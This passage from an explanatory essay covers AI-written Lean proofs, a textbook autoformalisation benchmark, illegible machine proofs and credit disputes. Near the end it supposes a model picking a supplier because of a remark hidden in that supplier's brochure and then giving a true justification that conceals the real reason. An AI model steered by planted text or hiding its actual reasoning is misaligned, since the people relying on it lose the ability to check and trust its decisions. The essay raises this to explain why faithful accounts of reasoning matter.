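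Nobody has compared the two orders of work with the same model and the same amount of computation. OpenAI's models in 2026 were far stronger than AlphaProof in 2024, so we can't conclude from the dates alone that solving first is better. A model can also mix the two approaches. Anthropic reports that Claude often writes parts of a proof in Lean while still looking for the rest, and appears to use them to test its hypotheses, so checkable steps may help the model find an answer as well as justify it.

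### Formalising a logic textbook

Fermat's Last Theorem already had an agreed formal statement, but a textbook of new definitions is a harder test of translation because a model has to write the statements as well as the proofs. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) built such a test from a logic textbook in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*. For each of 327 definitions, theorems and other items, a model received the passage, the Lean code it depended on, and a template with the required names. A program then checked whether the model's Lean code was equivalent to a reference version.

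The best pass rate among 17 models was 20.3 per cent, which Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7 both reached when they could compile their code and revise it. The weakest model's pass rate was 2.1 per cent. Most of the strongest models' failed attempts compiled without an error but differed in meaning from the reference.

A harder version of the task required models to translate whole subsections. When they worked as agents and could try repeatedly to compile their code, more of it ran but no more of it passed, and pass rates stayed in single digits. The compiler's error messages helped the models correct syntax but not meaning, as had happened when LINC's successors worked with ordinary sentences.

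An error made while building the test shows how hard such mistakes can be to find. One rule in the textbook lets a logician prove that something holds for every object by proving it for an arbitrary object $y$. The rule is valid only if nothing has been assumed about $y$. Without that condition, a logician could assume that $y$ is even and conclude that every number is even. The textbook states the condition at the end of a long definition, and the AI agent left it out.

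Lean accepted the faulty rule, and the problem appeared only when the agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on the rule. The agent couldn't determine whether the proof was difficult or the definition was wrong, and a human expert had to trace the failure to the missing condition. Experts spent about six person-months on the project and rewrote roughly 30 per cent of the major definitions, assumptions and core theorems.

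The 20.3 per cent is a low estimate of what the models could do. The checking program accepts only code it can prove equivalent to the reference, so it can reject a correct translation that is written differently. The models also predate the rapid improvement of mid-2026. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta's formalisation of 26 textbooks, published in May, was full of errors, but that independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's in November. By then Anthropic could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

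### Justifying an answer without revealing its origin

A Lean proof can be checkable without being legible to people. OpenAI's October results included a proof, with a Lean version, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimisation problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the accompanying paper impossible to read without AI help, and its central construction bizarre. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that another OpenAI paper contains pages of routine preparation and then introduces its main idea without comment. He writes that the Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding".

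Better writing could fix that. OpenAI now calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and has recruited experts to organise groups that will interpret them. But even a well-written proof doesn't necessarily show how the model found it. The model may have tried many approaches, recognised a pattern from another field, or guessed the result and worked backwards. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI supplied its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results.

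None of this affects whether a theorem is true, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. Human mathematicians also leave their false starts out of their papers, but someone who wants to solve the next problem might learn a lot from those false starts.

A proof's origin also matters for credit. When OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, rumours were already circulating about where the proof had come from. OpenAI denied the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that the dispute affects whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. Lean can't settle the dispute, because a valid proof passes its check regardless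 of who had the idea first.

Outside mathematics, how a model reached an answer can affect whether to trust the answer at all. Suppose a company asks a model to choose among five adequate suppliers. A translator could write a true and convincing case for any of them. If the model chose one because of a remark hidden in that supplier's brochure, the case written afterwards would be true but would conceal the reason for the choice, which an honest account of the model's reasoning would have revealed.

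The same is true when people want to predict what a system will do next. If a self-driving car stops because it mistakes a pedestrian for a red light, a separate model could look at the same photograph and write a sound justification for stopping. People could then check this decision, but the justification wouldn't warn them that an ambulance using the same network might hit a pedestrian, because ambulances can drive through red lights.
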